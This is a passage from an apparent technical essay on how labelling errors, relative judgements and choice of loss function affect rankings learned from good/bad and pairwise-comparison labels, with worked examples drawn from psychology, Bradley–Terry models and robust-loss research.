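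Constant error rates meet all three requirements. So does a labeller who makes both kinds of error equally often and errs more on borderline options than on clear ones, which is a natural way to model errors caused by difficulty. The requirements are sufficient but not necessary. For example, clinicians who test more as risk rises violate the requirement about close calls, because the missed-positive rate falls as q rises among patients with a risk below one half, but the order is still correct.

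The theorem comes with a bound on the damage from imperfect learning. Regret is again the shortfall from the best achievable AUC. Write J_min for the smallest J of any option and, as before, π for the share of truly good items and π̄ for the share of "good" labels. Then

clean regret ≤ (1/J_min) × π̄(1 − π̄)/(π(1 − π)) × noisy regret.

With constant error rates, the same expression was an equation, with J in place of J_min. Here it is an upper limit, because the errors shrink each gap between true rates to no less than J_min times its size, and most gaps may shrink by less. If half the items are good, half the labels are "good" and the noisiest option has J = 0.4, a scorer that falls 0.01 short on noisy labels falls at most 0.025 short on clean ones. A single option with J = 0.02 raises that limit to 0.5, which guarantees nothing. The order is still safe with unlimited data, but the bound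 is no longer useful for a learner with limited data.

### Labels relative to local rivals

A teacher who grades on a curve calls an essay good if it is better than the others in the class. Some good essays in a strong class therefore get a "bad" label, which makes α high, and some bad essays in a weak class get a "good" label, which makes β high. These error rates put B above A in the first example of this section. Even if each label compares an essay fairly with the rest of its class, merging the two classes into one list can produce a wrong order.

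Psychologists have found a similar pattern in how people learn from rewards. Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues (2018), in *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning*, asked 60 people to choose repeatedly between abstract symbols that won or lost money. The symbols came in four fixed pairs. In two pairs, participants could win money, €1 in one pair and 10 cents in the other. In the other two, they could lose the same amounts. Within each pair, one symbol produced the gain or loss 75% of the time and the other 25%, and otherwise nothing happened. Participants saw each pair 20 times in a session and completed two sessions with different symbols. They then took a surprise test without feedback, in which they had to pick the more valuable symbol from each of the 28 possible pairings of the second session's eight symbols, four times per pairing.

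Participants did better than chance in the test but made systematic mistakes. They chose the better symbol of the 10-cent winning pair, worth 7.5 cents a turn on average, in 71% of the choices in which it appeared. They chose the worse symbol of the €1 winning pair, worth 25 cents, in only 41%. They also chose a symbol that lost 2.5 cents on average more often than one that gained 2.5 cents (apparently 56% against 42%, though the paper prints the two figures in the opposite order). Both inversions also appeared when participants chose directly between the two symbols, so they did not result from averaging over different alternatives.

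To explain the mistakes, Bavard and colleagues compared several models of how people store the value of an outcome. In an "absolute" model, the learner records the sum of money. In a "relative" model, the learner records 1 for the better outcome available in that pair and 0 for the worse one, so winning 10 cents, winning €1 and avoiding a loss all count as 1. This learner in effect labels each outcome "good" or "bad" by comparing it with the alternative in the pair. A hybrid of the two models fitted the choices best overall, with an average weight of about one half on the relative part in the final test. The values in the last column come from applying that weight to each symbol's average outcomes.

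| Symbol | Average payoff (€) | Relative value | Half-and-half mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins €1, 75% of the time | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Wins €1, 25% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Wins 10 cents, 75% | 0.075 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Wins 10 cents, 25% | 0.025 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Loses 10 cents, 25% | −0.025 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| Loses 10 cents, 75% | −0.075 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Loses €1, 25% | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Loses €1, 75% | −0.75 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

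A purely relative learner would prefer a symbol that loses 25 cents a turn to one that gains 25 cents. The mixture is less extreme, ranking the best and worst symbols correctly and reproducing both inversions that participants showed in the middle of the list.

Relative coding helps people while they are learning within a pair but can hurt their later choices. The two symbols in a 10-cent pair differ by only 5 cents on average, against 50 cents in a €1 pair, so a learner that records money has a much weaker signal when the stakes are small. Relative coding makes the difference equally large in both. It also explains how avoiding a shock or a fine can be rewarding, which is an old puzzle, and participants did learn to avoid losses as well as they learned to win. Those with a higher relative weight chose better in the 10-cent pairs and worse in the final test, where the weight accounted for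 42% of the variation in accuracy. Since the weight comes from fitting a model to the participants' own choices, that figure describes the trade-off but does not independently test it.

The inversions do not look like simple forgetfulness, because relative coding was stronger when people had more feedback. The relative model fitted better in the second half of a session than in the first, and the relative weight was higher in the experiment where half the trials revealed what the rejected symbol would have paid. The weight was also higher in people who noticed that the symbols came in fixed pairs. Nobody had told the participants about the final test, and relative coding suited the task they knew about. In *The construction and deconstruction of sub-optimal preferences through range-adapting reinforcement learning*, Bavard, Rustichini and Palminteri (2020) derive a related and counterintuitive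 prediction, that people should adapt more to the local range when outcomes are less uncertain.

Bavard and Palminteri later tested which alternatives matter, in *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning*, by varying the spread of rewards and offering either two or three options. They compared a rule that divides each reward by a measure of all the alternatives with a range rule that uses only the highest and lowest values, (value − lowest)/(highest − lowest). The range rule, with an added curve for options in the middle, described people's choices better. Under the basic range rule, an option worth 40 that is the best of its group has a value of 1, while an option worth 60 in a group ranging from 20 to 100 has a value of one half. Adding an option between the extremes of either group changes neither value.

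Researchers still disagree about the mechanism. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, propose that people add an internal reward of 1 whenever they reach their goal of picking the best option available, rather than rescaling the money. A later paper, *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making*, suggests that people may come to favour the better symbol of each pair because they choose it more often. Under either mechanism, an option gains an advantage from being better than the one it was paired with, so a mediocre option from a weak pair can rank above a better option from a strong pair.

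Relative labels can invert the ranking when the comparison groups are fixed. Suppose that labellers always mark the better of two options as "good". If A (true rate 0.8) is only compared with an option at 0.9, and B (0.6) only with one at 0.3, A never gets a "good" label and B always does. If each of the four options is compared with the other three equally often, A gets a "good" label two times in three and B one time in three, which restores the correct order.

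## Comparison labels

In the last example, the order of A and B depended on which rivals they faced. A comparison label also records which option lost, so a learner can account for how strong each option's rivals were. Most learners do this with the Bradley–Terry model. Much as before, label errors don't change the order if the flip rate is below one half and the same for every pair, and the learner sees every pair equally often. If the flip rate varies between pairs, or the learner sees some pairs more than others, the order can reverse even when most labels for every pair are right.

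### The Bradley–Terry model

In this model, the probability p that A beats B is a logistic function of the difference between their scores, s:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B))).

Options with equal scores each have an even chance of winning. A lead of one point gives A a 73% chance, two points 88% and three points 95%. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) notes that the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p) equals the score gap, so a learner can also convert any win rate into a gap. Bradley and Terry gave the model its present form in 1952, but *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026) traces the idea back to Zermelo.

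Under this model, odds multiply, so if A's odds against B are 3 to 1 and B's odds against C are 2 to 1, A's odds against C must be 6 to 1. A learner can therefore rank two options that nobody has compared directly, as long as a chain of other comparisons links them. The multiplication rule is a strong assumption, however, because people's choices need not follow it.

A judge who gives each option in the running pair a fresh good-or-bad verdict, and starts again whenever the two verdicts agree, picks A 73% of the time, like the error-free votes in the jury example. This procedure follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly if each option's score is the logarithm of q/(1 − q), which is 1.39 for A and 0.41 for B. These scores rank options in the same order as q. B wins the other 27% of the time because error-free judges sometimes prefer B, so those wins are not label errors.

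### One flip rate for every pair

The *flip rate*, ε, is the probability that a comparison label names the wrong option. A recorded win for A is either a true win that came through intact or a true loss that flipped, so A's observed win rate is

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, use the same relation with a separate ε for each pair. Subtracting one half from both sides gives

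observed win rate − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½).

The factor 1 − 2ε is the signal strength J when both error rates equal ε. It is positive when ε is below one half and negative when ε is above one half. The table shows the effect on the running pair and on a more lopsided pair where the better option truly wins 99% of the time.

| Flip rate ε | A beats B | Score gap | Lopsided pair | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
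| 0 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 4.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 2.11 |
| 0.3 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.45 | −0.18 | 0.40 | −0.40 |

Constant errors shrank every gap between observed good rates by the same factor. They do the same to each win rate's distance from one half, but they shrink large gaps between Bradley–Terry scores more than small ones. A flip rate of 0.1 leaves 78% of the small score gap and only 46% of the large one, because no option can win more than 1 − ε of its recorded comparisons. At ε = 0.1, even an option that truly always wins appears only 2.2 points ahead.

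Flips also raise the number of labels a learner needs. By the normal approximation, a majority vote on the running pair needs about 21 comparisons to be right 99% of the time without flips, about 160 at ε = 0.3, and about 650 at ε = 0.4.

Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, measured how label errors affect a trained model's accuracy. They paired images of handwritten digits and drew each label from a Bradley–Terry model with the digit as the score, so that a nine nearly always beats a two. They then flipped a share ε of the labels at random and trained a neural network on 10,000 pairs. With the standard Bradley–Terry loss, the network picked the larger digit in 89.8% of test pairs when no labels were flipped, 80.8% at ε = 0.1, 66.2% at 0.3 and 58.3% at 0.4. Some other losses held up better. At these flip rates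 the larger digit is still more likely to be labelled the winner, so the drop probably reflects limited data and a network that had 100 passes in which to memorise wrong labels. They tested no flip rate above 0.4, so the experiment doesn't show whether label errors can invert the ranking.

### Shuffling the answer positions

A rater who sees two answers side by side may favour the first one. The error rate then depends on whether the better answer comes first or second. Suppose the rater never errs when the first answer is better but wrongly picks it in 40% of comparisons where the second is better. If A always comes first, its observed win rate against B is 0.84. If A always comes second, its observed win rate is 0.44, so B appears better.

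Showing each answer first half the time solves the problem. A's observed win rate becomes the average of the two figures, 0.64, which is what a flip rate of 0.2 would produce. This works for any pair because the better answer comes first half the time, so the chance of a wrong label is the average of the two error rates.

Nishimori and colleagues prove a related lemma about the training loss. They write ε_p for the error rate when the first answer is better, ε_n for the rate when the second is better, and π_p for the share of comparisons in which the first is better. According to the lemma, the two rates are equivalent to a single flip rate of

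π_p ε_p + (1 − π_p) ε_n.

If π_p is one half, as it is after shuffling, this is the plain average. The proof relies on the fact that swapping the two answers and reversing the label does not change the loss, which depends only on the difference between their scores. We can therefore imagine swapping each record with probability one half, which makes both kinds of error equally common.

However, the imagined swaps take place after the rater has chosen, and the formula averages over the whole data set, so it doesn't establish that any particular pair has this flip rate. If A always came second, the formula gives a flip rate of 0.29 for the running pair, which is below one half. But A still has only 44% of the recorded wins, and swapping the columns afterwards doesn't change that, so a learner trained on the record will rank B first. The developer has to shuffle the positions before the raters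 see the pair.

Even that doesn't help with errors that depend on the answer itself. Nishimori and colleagues give the example of an annotator who systematically favours GPT-4's answers over GPT-3's, whatever their quality. This bias is the same in either position, so the flip rate is low for pairs where GPT-4 did better and high for pairs where it did worse, and no single ε describes the data.

### Flip rates that differ between pairs

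Flip rates probably vary between pairs. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis excludes such variation, and note that annotators are more likely to mislabel similar responses than distinct ones. Xu and colleagues argue that long or hard-to-read responses tire annotators and lead to more mistakes. Their method estimates a flip rate for each pair from the length and predictability of the responses and the gap between their scores.

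If the flip rate for a pair exceeds one half, the recorded majority for that pair is wrong. But a fitted ranking can be wrong even when every flip rate is below one half and every recorded majority is right. This can happen with three options whose true win rates follow the Bradley–Terry model, even if errors affect only one pair.

| Pair | True win rate | Flip rate | Observed win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
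| A over B | 0.55 | 0 | 0.55 |
| B over C | 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 |
| A over C | 0.874 | 0.4 | 0.575 |

This could happen if A and C are nearly identical answers, except that C contains one wrong figure. Raters easily overlook the error when they compare C with A, but B is different enough from C that they check. In the recorded labels, A still beats both B and C, and B still beats C.

With equal numbers of comparisons, however, A's observed win rates add up to 0.55 + 0.575 = 1.125 and B's add up to 0.45 + 0.85 = 1.30, so the Bradley–Terry fit ranks B first. With C's score set to 0, the fitted scores are 1.04 for B and 0.79 for A, while the true scores are 1.73 and 1.94. The fit predicts that B will beat A 56% of the time, although A won 55% of their direct comparisons. The flip rate for A and C is 0.4 in this example, but any rate above about 0.17 puts B first.

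The fit gives each option a single score based on all of that option's results. A's narrow win over C lowers A's score, and B's easy win over C raises B's. Together these outweigh the direct comparison between A and B, so B ranks first. More comparisons of A with C make the fit worse, and a learner with no comparisons between those two would have ranked A first.

Another rule can give the right order from the same data. It gives each option one point for every rival it beats in a majority of their comparisons, so A gets two points, B one and C none. Balcan and colleagues' method, which sorts items by predicted wins, would also put A first if its classifier predicted each recorded majority.

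### Why the fit ranks by total wins

The usual method is to choose the scores that make the recorded labels most probable. At the best fit, each option's predicted number of wins equals its recorded number. If the predicted number were too low, raising that option's score would make the labels more probable. An option's predicted wins also rise with its score, so if every pair is compared the same number of times, the option with more recorded wins must get the higher score.

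Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove this and show that the resulting order is the one given by the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks candidates by how often voters place them above other candidates. The result holds whether or not the win rates follow the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes unlimited data and a learner that can give any score to any option.

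When every pair is equally common, a constant flip rate ε below ½ does not change how options rank by the sum of their win probabilities against the others. With n options, each option's observed sum is (n − 1)ε plus (1 − 2ε) times its true sum, so the option with the higher true sum also has the higher observed sum.

*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) points out that the link to the Borda count may fail when some pairs are compared more often than others. A constant flip rate can then invert the ranking too. Suppose the only comparisons are W against Z, which W truly wins 99% of the time, and X against Y and Y against Z, which X and Y respectively win 90% of the time. On the true scores, W is 4.60 points above Z and X is 4.39 points above Z, so W is slightly better than X. With a flip rate of 0.1 for every pair, W's lead over Z shrinks to 2.11. X's lead over Z is the sum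 of two steps, each of which shrinks only from 2.20 to 1.52, so it falls to 3.03 and X ranks first.

Without flips, such a chain would be enough. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* gives the standard result that, for a fixed number of options, the fit recovers the true scores as comparisons accumulate if chains of comparisons connect all the options. But this result assumes that the recorded win rates follow the model, and flips break that assumption by shrinking large gaps more than small ones, which penalises an option whose lead rests on one lopsided comparison.

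### Raters who disagree

If A wins 60% of its comparisons with B, the split may come from label errors or from a close call between the two. As with single labels, these causes look the same in the record. The split may also occur without any errors, if 60% of raters always prefer A and 40% always prefer B. A Bradley–Terry learner fits the same score gap of 0.41 in all three cases, because it treats any disagreement as noise around a single set of scores.

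Siththaranjan and colleagues call the missing information *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects a label but is not an input to the model that learns from it, such as the rater's identity or the instructions the rater was following. In their analysis, each rater may be perfectly consistent, but the model learns only from the mixture of their choices.

Suppose A is worth one point more than B to 60% of people, and B is worth ten points more than A to the other 40%. If everyone labels their preference correctly, A wins 60% of the comparisons, so the learner ranks A first. But B is worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4 points more than A on average.

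This is an inversion if the target is average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their comparisons teaches the chatbot to leave the grant out. This spares the majority a small inconvenience but deprives poorer students of information they need to afford college.

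If the target is the majority's choice, the ranking is correct. Two reasons to prefer that target are that it gives every person the same weight and that it doesn't require anyone to decide whether one person's ten points equal another's. Siththaranjan and colleagues mostly worry about ignoring strong preferences, but they also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The true good rate q is similar to the majority target in that it counts how many judges would call an option good and ignores how much they care.

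A developer cannot recover average utility from comparisons by changing the algorithm. Suppose the 60% gained ten points from A and the 40% gained one point from B. A would then be better by 5.6 points on average, but the labels would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, for this reason, no deterministic learner can always recover the order of average utilities, even with unlimited comparisons. Numerical ratings would contain the missing information. Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that ordinary least-squares regression on each person's utilities recovers the averages. In practice, this requires people to use the rating scale in the same way.

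The fitted ranking always agrees with the majority when there are only two options, but with three it can go against both the majority and the average. In one of the paper's proofs, 60% of people value A at 10 and the rest value it at 0, 90% value B at 3 and the rest value it at 1, and everyone values C at 2. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2. A beats B and C with 60% of the votes each, and B beats C with 90%. A's win rates add up to 1.2 and B's to 1.3, so the learner ranks B first. This is the same pattern as in the flipped example, although everyone here labels honestly. One can still defend B as a compromise, since it is nobody's last choice and A is the last choice of 40%. But that is an argument for the Borda count as a voting rule, and a developer who doesn't know the rule is unlikely to have chosen it for that reason.

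Under the Borda count, annotators can also benefit from labeling dishonestly, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. In this case, if more than one in six of A's supporters falsely say that they prefer C to B, B's total drops below A's and A ranks first. This corrects the ranking by both the majority and the average standard, so a quality check that removed the false labels would restore the inversion.

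Hidden context can also be harmless. If each option's value to a random person is its average plus a random deviation, and the deviations are independent and have the same distribution for every option, the fitted order matches the order of average utilities under a mild further condition. The two orders can differ when people disagree more about some options than others. Siththaranjan and colleagues simulated such a case with options numbered from 0 to 1, each with an average utility equal to its number. Everyone agreed on the value of options below 0.8, but an option at 0.8 or above was worth twice its number to half the population and nothing to the other half. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count, which ranks the best fifth of the options level with those whose average utility is between 0.35 and 0.45.

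Their experiment with language models used a public data set of paired chatbot answers. Raters had judged some pairs by which answer was more helpful and others by which was less harmful. The team trained one reward model on each kind of label and a third on both, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained only on helpfulness scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52.4% of these prompts, compared with 3.7% for the model trained only on harmlessness and 25.1% for the model trained on both.

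These figures come from a data set that the researchers altered. In the original, the prompt usually revealed which standard the raters had used, so a reward model could learn to apply the right one. To hide the standard, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the pairs by the opposite standard. When GPT-3.5 applied the same standard as the human raters, it agreed with them 63% of the time, so the combined data probably contain ordinary label errors as well as hidden context.

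The paper's remedy is a reward model that gives each answer a range of possible scores, which is wide where the labels conflict. One version ranked the harmful answer higher for 32.1% of the jailbreak prompts when the team compared average scores, and for 13.4% when they compared scores near the bottom of each range. Either way, it picked the more helpful answer on 66.2% of harmless prompts, two percentage points below the standard combined model.

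## What the learning method adds

In the last section's three-option example, the Bradley–Terry fit put B first, while counting pairwise majorities put A first. The labels were the same, so the difference came from the learning method. A method combines a *loss function*, the penalty that training is meant to minimise, with a *model class*, the set of possible scorers. Some combinations get the order wrong even when error rates are constant and J is positive, conditions under which a counting learner would get it right.

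### Losses that preserve order

Let y be 1 for a "good" label and −1 for a "bad" one, and let s be the item's score. Many losses depend only on the product z = ys, called the *margin*, which is positive when the sign of the score agrees with the label. The 0–1 loss is 1 when z is negative and 0 when it is positive. The sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + e^z), is a smooth version of the 0–1 loss. Bradley–Terry learners minimise the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^−z), where z is the winner's score minus the loser's.

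Let γ be the probability that a label is correct, whether the item is good or bad, so that α = β = 1 − γ and J = 2γ − 1. A wrong label reverses the sign of z. If L(f) is the average loss of a scorer f on clean labels, its average loss on noisy labels is

noisy L(f) = γ L(f) + (1 − γ) × (average of ℓ(−z)).

Now suppose that ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) equals a constant c for every z, which makes ℓ a *symmetric loss*. The last average is then c − L(f), and

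noisy L(f) = (2γ − 1) L(f) + (1 − γ)c.

The second term is the same for every scorer, so it cancels when a learner compares two of them:

noisy L(f) − noisy L(g) = (2γ − 1)(L(f) − L(g)).

Haddad calls losses with this property *order-preserving*. When γ is above one half, the scorer with the lower noisy loss also has the lower clean loss. When γ is below one half, the learner picks the worse of any two scorers. At γ = 0.4, scorers with clean 0–1 losses of 0.1 and 0.3 have noisy losses of 0.58 and 0.54, so the learner picks the second. Haddad's experiments don't go below γ = 0.51, so they don't test this case.

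The identity preserves the order of scorers, but not necessarily the order of options. If an option's observed good rate is above one half, even slightly, its average sigmoid loss keeps falling as its score rises. A flexible learner will therefore push both A and B towards the highest possible score, so they tie. To separate them, the learner can apply the loss to pairs, where z is the score of an item labelled "good" minus the score of one labelled "bad". The AUC corresponds to the 0–1 loss on such pairs.

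Haddad trained linear models on four data sets with both versions of the sigmoid loss. The version for pairs tended to do best at high error rates. The version for single items did much worse than the other methods on two search data sets, even without added errors. Haddad suggests that this version was hard to optimise. Ties of this kind may also have contributed.

### Limits of the identity

The derivation assumes equal error rates for good and bad items. According to a footnote in Haddad's paper, the results hold almost unchanged without this assumption, which is true for pairs but not for single items. In the earlier case with α = 0.4 and β = 0, J was positive (0.6), but rejecting both A and B had the lower 0–1 loss on noisy labels, while accepting both had the lower loss on clean labels.

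Haddad's proof for pairs also assumes, without stating it, that half the items are good. In general, the clean difference is multiplied by the factor from the AUC relation, which equals 2γ − 1 when the classes are balanced. If γ is 0.9 but only 1% of items are good, the factor is about 0.08 instead of 0.8. It still has the same sign as J, so the learner ranks the same scorer higher but needs far more data to detect the difference. For comparison labels with a constant flip rate, the identity holds without this correction, with γ = 1 − ε.

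Haddad also lists the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − z), as symmetric, whereas Nishimori and colleagues list it as not symmetric. The sum ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) is 2 when z is between −1 and 1, but 1 + |z| outside that range, so the hinge loss is symmetric only for small scores. Suppose γ = 0.9 and a perfect scorer has a clean margin of 30 on every item. Its clean hinge loss is zero, but its loss is 31 on the one label in ten that is wrong, so its average noisy loss is 3.1. A useless scorer that gives every item a zero has a loss of 1 on both clean and noisy labels, so its noisy loss is lower than the perfect scorer's.

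The logistic loss fails in the same way. On noisy labels, it is 3.0 for the perfect scorer and 0.69 for the useless one. Haddad uses this effect to prove that the logistic loss isn't order-preserving. Multiplying a good scorer's outputs by ever larger numbers drives its clean loss to zero and its noisy loss to infinity.

### Why the logistic loss usually works anyway

Training can also shrink the scores. Dividing the perfect scorer's outputs by 14 leaves its ranking unchanged and cuts its noisy logistic loss to 0.33, well below the useless scorer's loss.

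A model flexible enough to give each option its own score goes further. For an option with observed good rate g, the average logistic loss is g ln(1 + e^−s) + (1 − g) ln(1 + e^s), which is lowest at

s = ln(g/(1 − g)).

This score rises with g, so the learner ranks options in the same order as a counting learner. At α = β = 0.3, A scores 0.49 and B scores 0.16, compared with 1.39 and 0.41 without errors. At α = β = 0.6, A scores −0.24 and B scores −0.08, so B ranks first. With a flexible model and unlimited data, the sign of J again determines the order, even though the logistic loss is not symmetric.

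*Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) gives a parallel result for classification. For any flip rate below one half, a learner that can choose any function classifies as well from noisy labels as from clean ones, under a broad group of losses that includes the logistic loss. However, a richer model class needs more data.

### Long and Servedio's construction

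With a restricted model, the logistic loss can fail even at a low error rate. Long and Servedio (2009), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, studied *boosting*, which builds a classifier as a weighted vote of simple rules. Many boosting methods minimise a *convex potential*, a loss such as the logistic that falls towards zero as the margin grows and whose slope never decreases. The loss on a confident mistake therefore grows at least in proportion to the size of the mistake.

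Their example has four items, all truly good, with two features each. The score must be a weighted sum of the features, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The first item, at (1, 0), is easy to classify. The other three lie close to the origin: a "puller" at (d, 5d) and two identical "penalizers" at (d, −d), where d is small. Using only the first feature gives all four items positive scores. Minimizing the logistic loss gives a different solution, which the table shows for d = 0.02 with 10% of labels flipped and unlimited data.

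| Item | Features | Weighted sum (w₁ = 2.45, w₂ = 9.27) | A separate score for each item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy item | (1, 0) | 2.45 | 2.20 |
| Puller | (0.02, 0.1) | 0.98 | 2.20 |
| Penalizers (two) | (0.02, −0.02) | −0.14 | 2.20 |

The weighted sum gives both penalizers a negative score, so half the items are on the wrong side of zero. To give the penalizers a score of 1 through the first feature alone, the learner would need w₁ = 50, and every flipped copy of the easy item would have a loss of about 50. Increasing w₂ instead gives a lower loss because it raises the puller's score five times as fast as it lowers each penalizer's, and it doesn't change the loss on the easy item.

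The original example cannot be ranked wrongly, because all four items are good. Adding a truly bad mirror image of each item, with the signs of both features reversed, turns it into a ranking problem. The best weights stay the same, because the score and the label both change sign. The bad images of the penalizers score 0.14, above the good penalizers at −0.14, and the clean AUC is 0.75. Ranking by the first feature alone would give an AUC of 1. Van Rooyen and co-authors note that the original example has a trivial solution if the model can add a constant to every score. The mirrored version has no such solution, because by symmetry the best constant is zero.

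Long and Servedio prove that for any convex potential and any flip rate above zero and below one half, some value of d makes the learner misclassify half the items. The data set depends on the potential and the flip rate, so the theorem doesn't predict this failure on typical data. Stopping training early doesn't prevent the failure, and neither does setting a limit in advance on the sum of the weights' absolute values. Long and Servedio also generated 100 data sets of 4,000 examples with 21 binary features, in which a majority vote of the features was always right before the flips. With 10% of labels flipped, three boosting methods had average training errors of 27% to 33%.

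Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, trace the failure in this example to the linear model, although many papers after Long and Servedio's had concluded that convex losses or boosting itself cannot tolerate label errors. They prove that a convex boosting method of the same general type learns the correct classifier on these data if it builds decision trees or nearest-neighbour classifiers instead of weighted sums. As the last column of the table shows, a model that can score each item separately gives all four the same moderate score, so no flipped label adds an especially large loss. Long and Servedio had given much the same explanation for why their result doesn't contradict earlier proofs that boosting works with rich models.

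### The unhinged loss

The other remedy is to change the loss. Van Rooyen and colleagues propose the *unhinged loss*, 1 − z, which is the hinge loss without its floor at zero. It is symmetric, since (1 − z) + (1 + z) = 2. Apart from rescaling and shifting, it is the only convex symmetric loss. Symmetry means that ℓ(z) = c − ℓ(−z) for some constant c. If ℓ is convex, the right-hand side is concave, so ℓ is both and must be a straight line.

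For a weighted sum with a limit on the size of its weights, the optimal weights are proportional to the average of y times the features. Random flips multiply this average by 2γ − 1, which keeps its direction the same when γ is above one half and reverses it when γ is below one half. In the example from the table, the weights are proportional to (1.06, 0.06), and all four good items get positive scores.

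Van Rooyen and colleagues tested this on samples of 800 items from a version of Long and Servedio's data with d = ½. At a flip rate of 0.4, the average error on clean labels was 42% for the hinge loss and zero for the unhinged loss. At 0.49, the averages were 47% and 34%, respectively.

Long and Servedio (2021) reply in *The perils of being unhinged* that a learner can be robust to label errors and still be inaccurate. If the puller moves up to about (0.02, 1) and the penalizers down to (0.02, −0.04), the unhinged weights are proportional to (1.06, 0.92), and both penalizers score below zero even if every label is correct. The unhinged loss rewards raising the margin on a correctly classified item as much as correcting a mistake, so the puller outweighs the penalizers. Random flips don't make the classifier worse, but it is no better than chance even without them. One of the real data sets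 in the 2015 paper shows a milder version of this problem. The unhinged loss had 19% error both with no flips and with 20% of labels flipped, while the hinge loss went from 5% to 21%.

The same trade-off can arise with ordinary losses. Van Rooyen and colleagues prove that a strong enough penalty on squared weights makes any smooth convex potential behave like the unhinged loss. The penalty keeps scores near zero, where the loss curve is almost straight.

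### Symmetric losses for reward models

Nishimori and colleagues apply symmetric losses to comparison labels. If error rates depend only on whether the first or second answer is better, and both rates are below one half, any two reward models rank in the same order by loss on noisy labels as on clean labels. They also prove that if a reward model ranks all answers correctly, and training raises a chatbot's reward under that model while keeping the chatbot close to its original version, the average true reward rises, even if the sizes of the score gaps are wrong. By the same argument, training with a fully inverted reward model lowers the average true reward.

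Another theorem in the paper is meant to guarantee the correct ranking for a broad group of losses, including the logistic loss. It assumes that every pair can occur and that the majority preference for each pair agrees with the true order. The three-option example from the last section meets both conditions if we treat its recorded win rates as the preferences, yet the logistic fit puts B first. The proof sketch matches the majority on each pair separately, but a reward model must derive the gaps between all pairs from one score per answer. This is another restriction on the model class.

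The sigmoid loss and the *ramp loss*, which falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 and is flat on either side, avoid this problem because they level off. Spreading the scores far apart in the order A, B, C brings the loss on all three pairs as low as it can go, so these losses put A first. The unhinged loss never levels off, and with a penalty on squared scores it ranks by total wins, which puts B first again.

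In the handwritten-digit experiment described earlier, the choice of loss made a large difference. The table gives accuracy on test pairs.

| Loss | No flips | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 89.8% | 80.8% | 66.2% | 58.3% |
| Hinge | 89.4% | 81.2% | 66.5% | 57.6% |
| Unhinged | 77.7% | 76.9% | 70.0% | 61.6% |
| Sigmoid | 91.2% | 88.9% | 80.9% | 68.8% |
| Ramp | 92.2% | 89.9% | 82.2% | 70.8% |

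The network was flexible, so Long and Servedio's construction probably doesn't explain the drop for the logistic loss. A more likely cause is the memorisation mentioned earlier, which the logistic loss encourages because its penalty has no upper limit. The sigmoid and ramp losses cap the penalty for a wrong label. The unhinged loss lost little accuracy at low flip rates but started from a much lower level, as Long and Servedio's criticism would suggest.

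The differences were smaller for language models. Nishimori and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model on 20,000 comparisons from each of two public data sets, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. GPT-4o-mini then judged how often the trained model's answers were more helpful than reference answers. With 40% of labels flipped, the win rate under the usual logistic loss fell from 84.5% to 79.6% on one data set and from 60.3% to 55.5% on the other. Under the sigmoid loss, it fell from 85.8% to 82.1% and from 63.3% to 60.7%. The ramp loss reached 79.7% on the first data set, about the same as the logistic loss. The flips were added to any errors already in the human labels and were equally likely for every pair, which is the case the theory covers.

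## Learners that act on their own ranking

In the examples so far, the learner's ranking did not affect which options received labels, but in practice it often does. A search engine collects clicks mainly on the pages it already ranks first, and a chatbot in training gets labels only for answers it has written. Such a learner can stop receiving the labels that would correct it, and wrong labels can change what it produces as well as how it ranks.

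### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, describe a bias that affects any learner that avoids options that have turned out badly. They call it the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and never sat on a stove lid again, even a cold one.

Suppose A is good 70% of the time and B 60%, and there are no label errors. The learner tries each option once and then always picks the one with the higher average. With probability 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, A's first label is "bad" and B's is "good". A's average is then zero, while B's always stays above zero because it includes a "good" label, so the learner never tries A again. With α = β = 0.2, the observed good rates are 0.62 and 0.56, and the probability that the learner abandons A in this way rises to 0.38 × 0.56, or about 0.21.

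The learner can also abandon A later, after the first two labels agree. If we count those cases and break ties with a coin flip, the learner ends up choosing B permanently about 35% of the time without label errors and about 41% of the time with them. A learner that kept labelling both options would rank them correctly with or without these errors.

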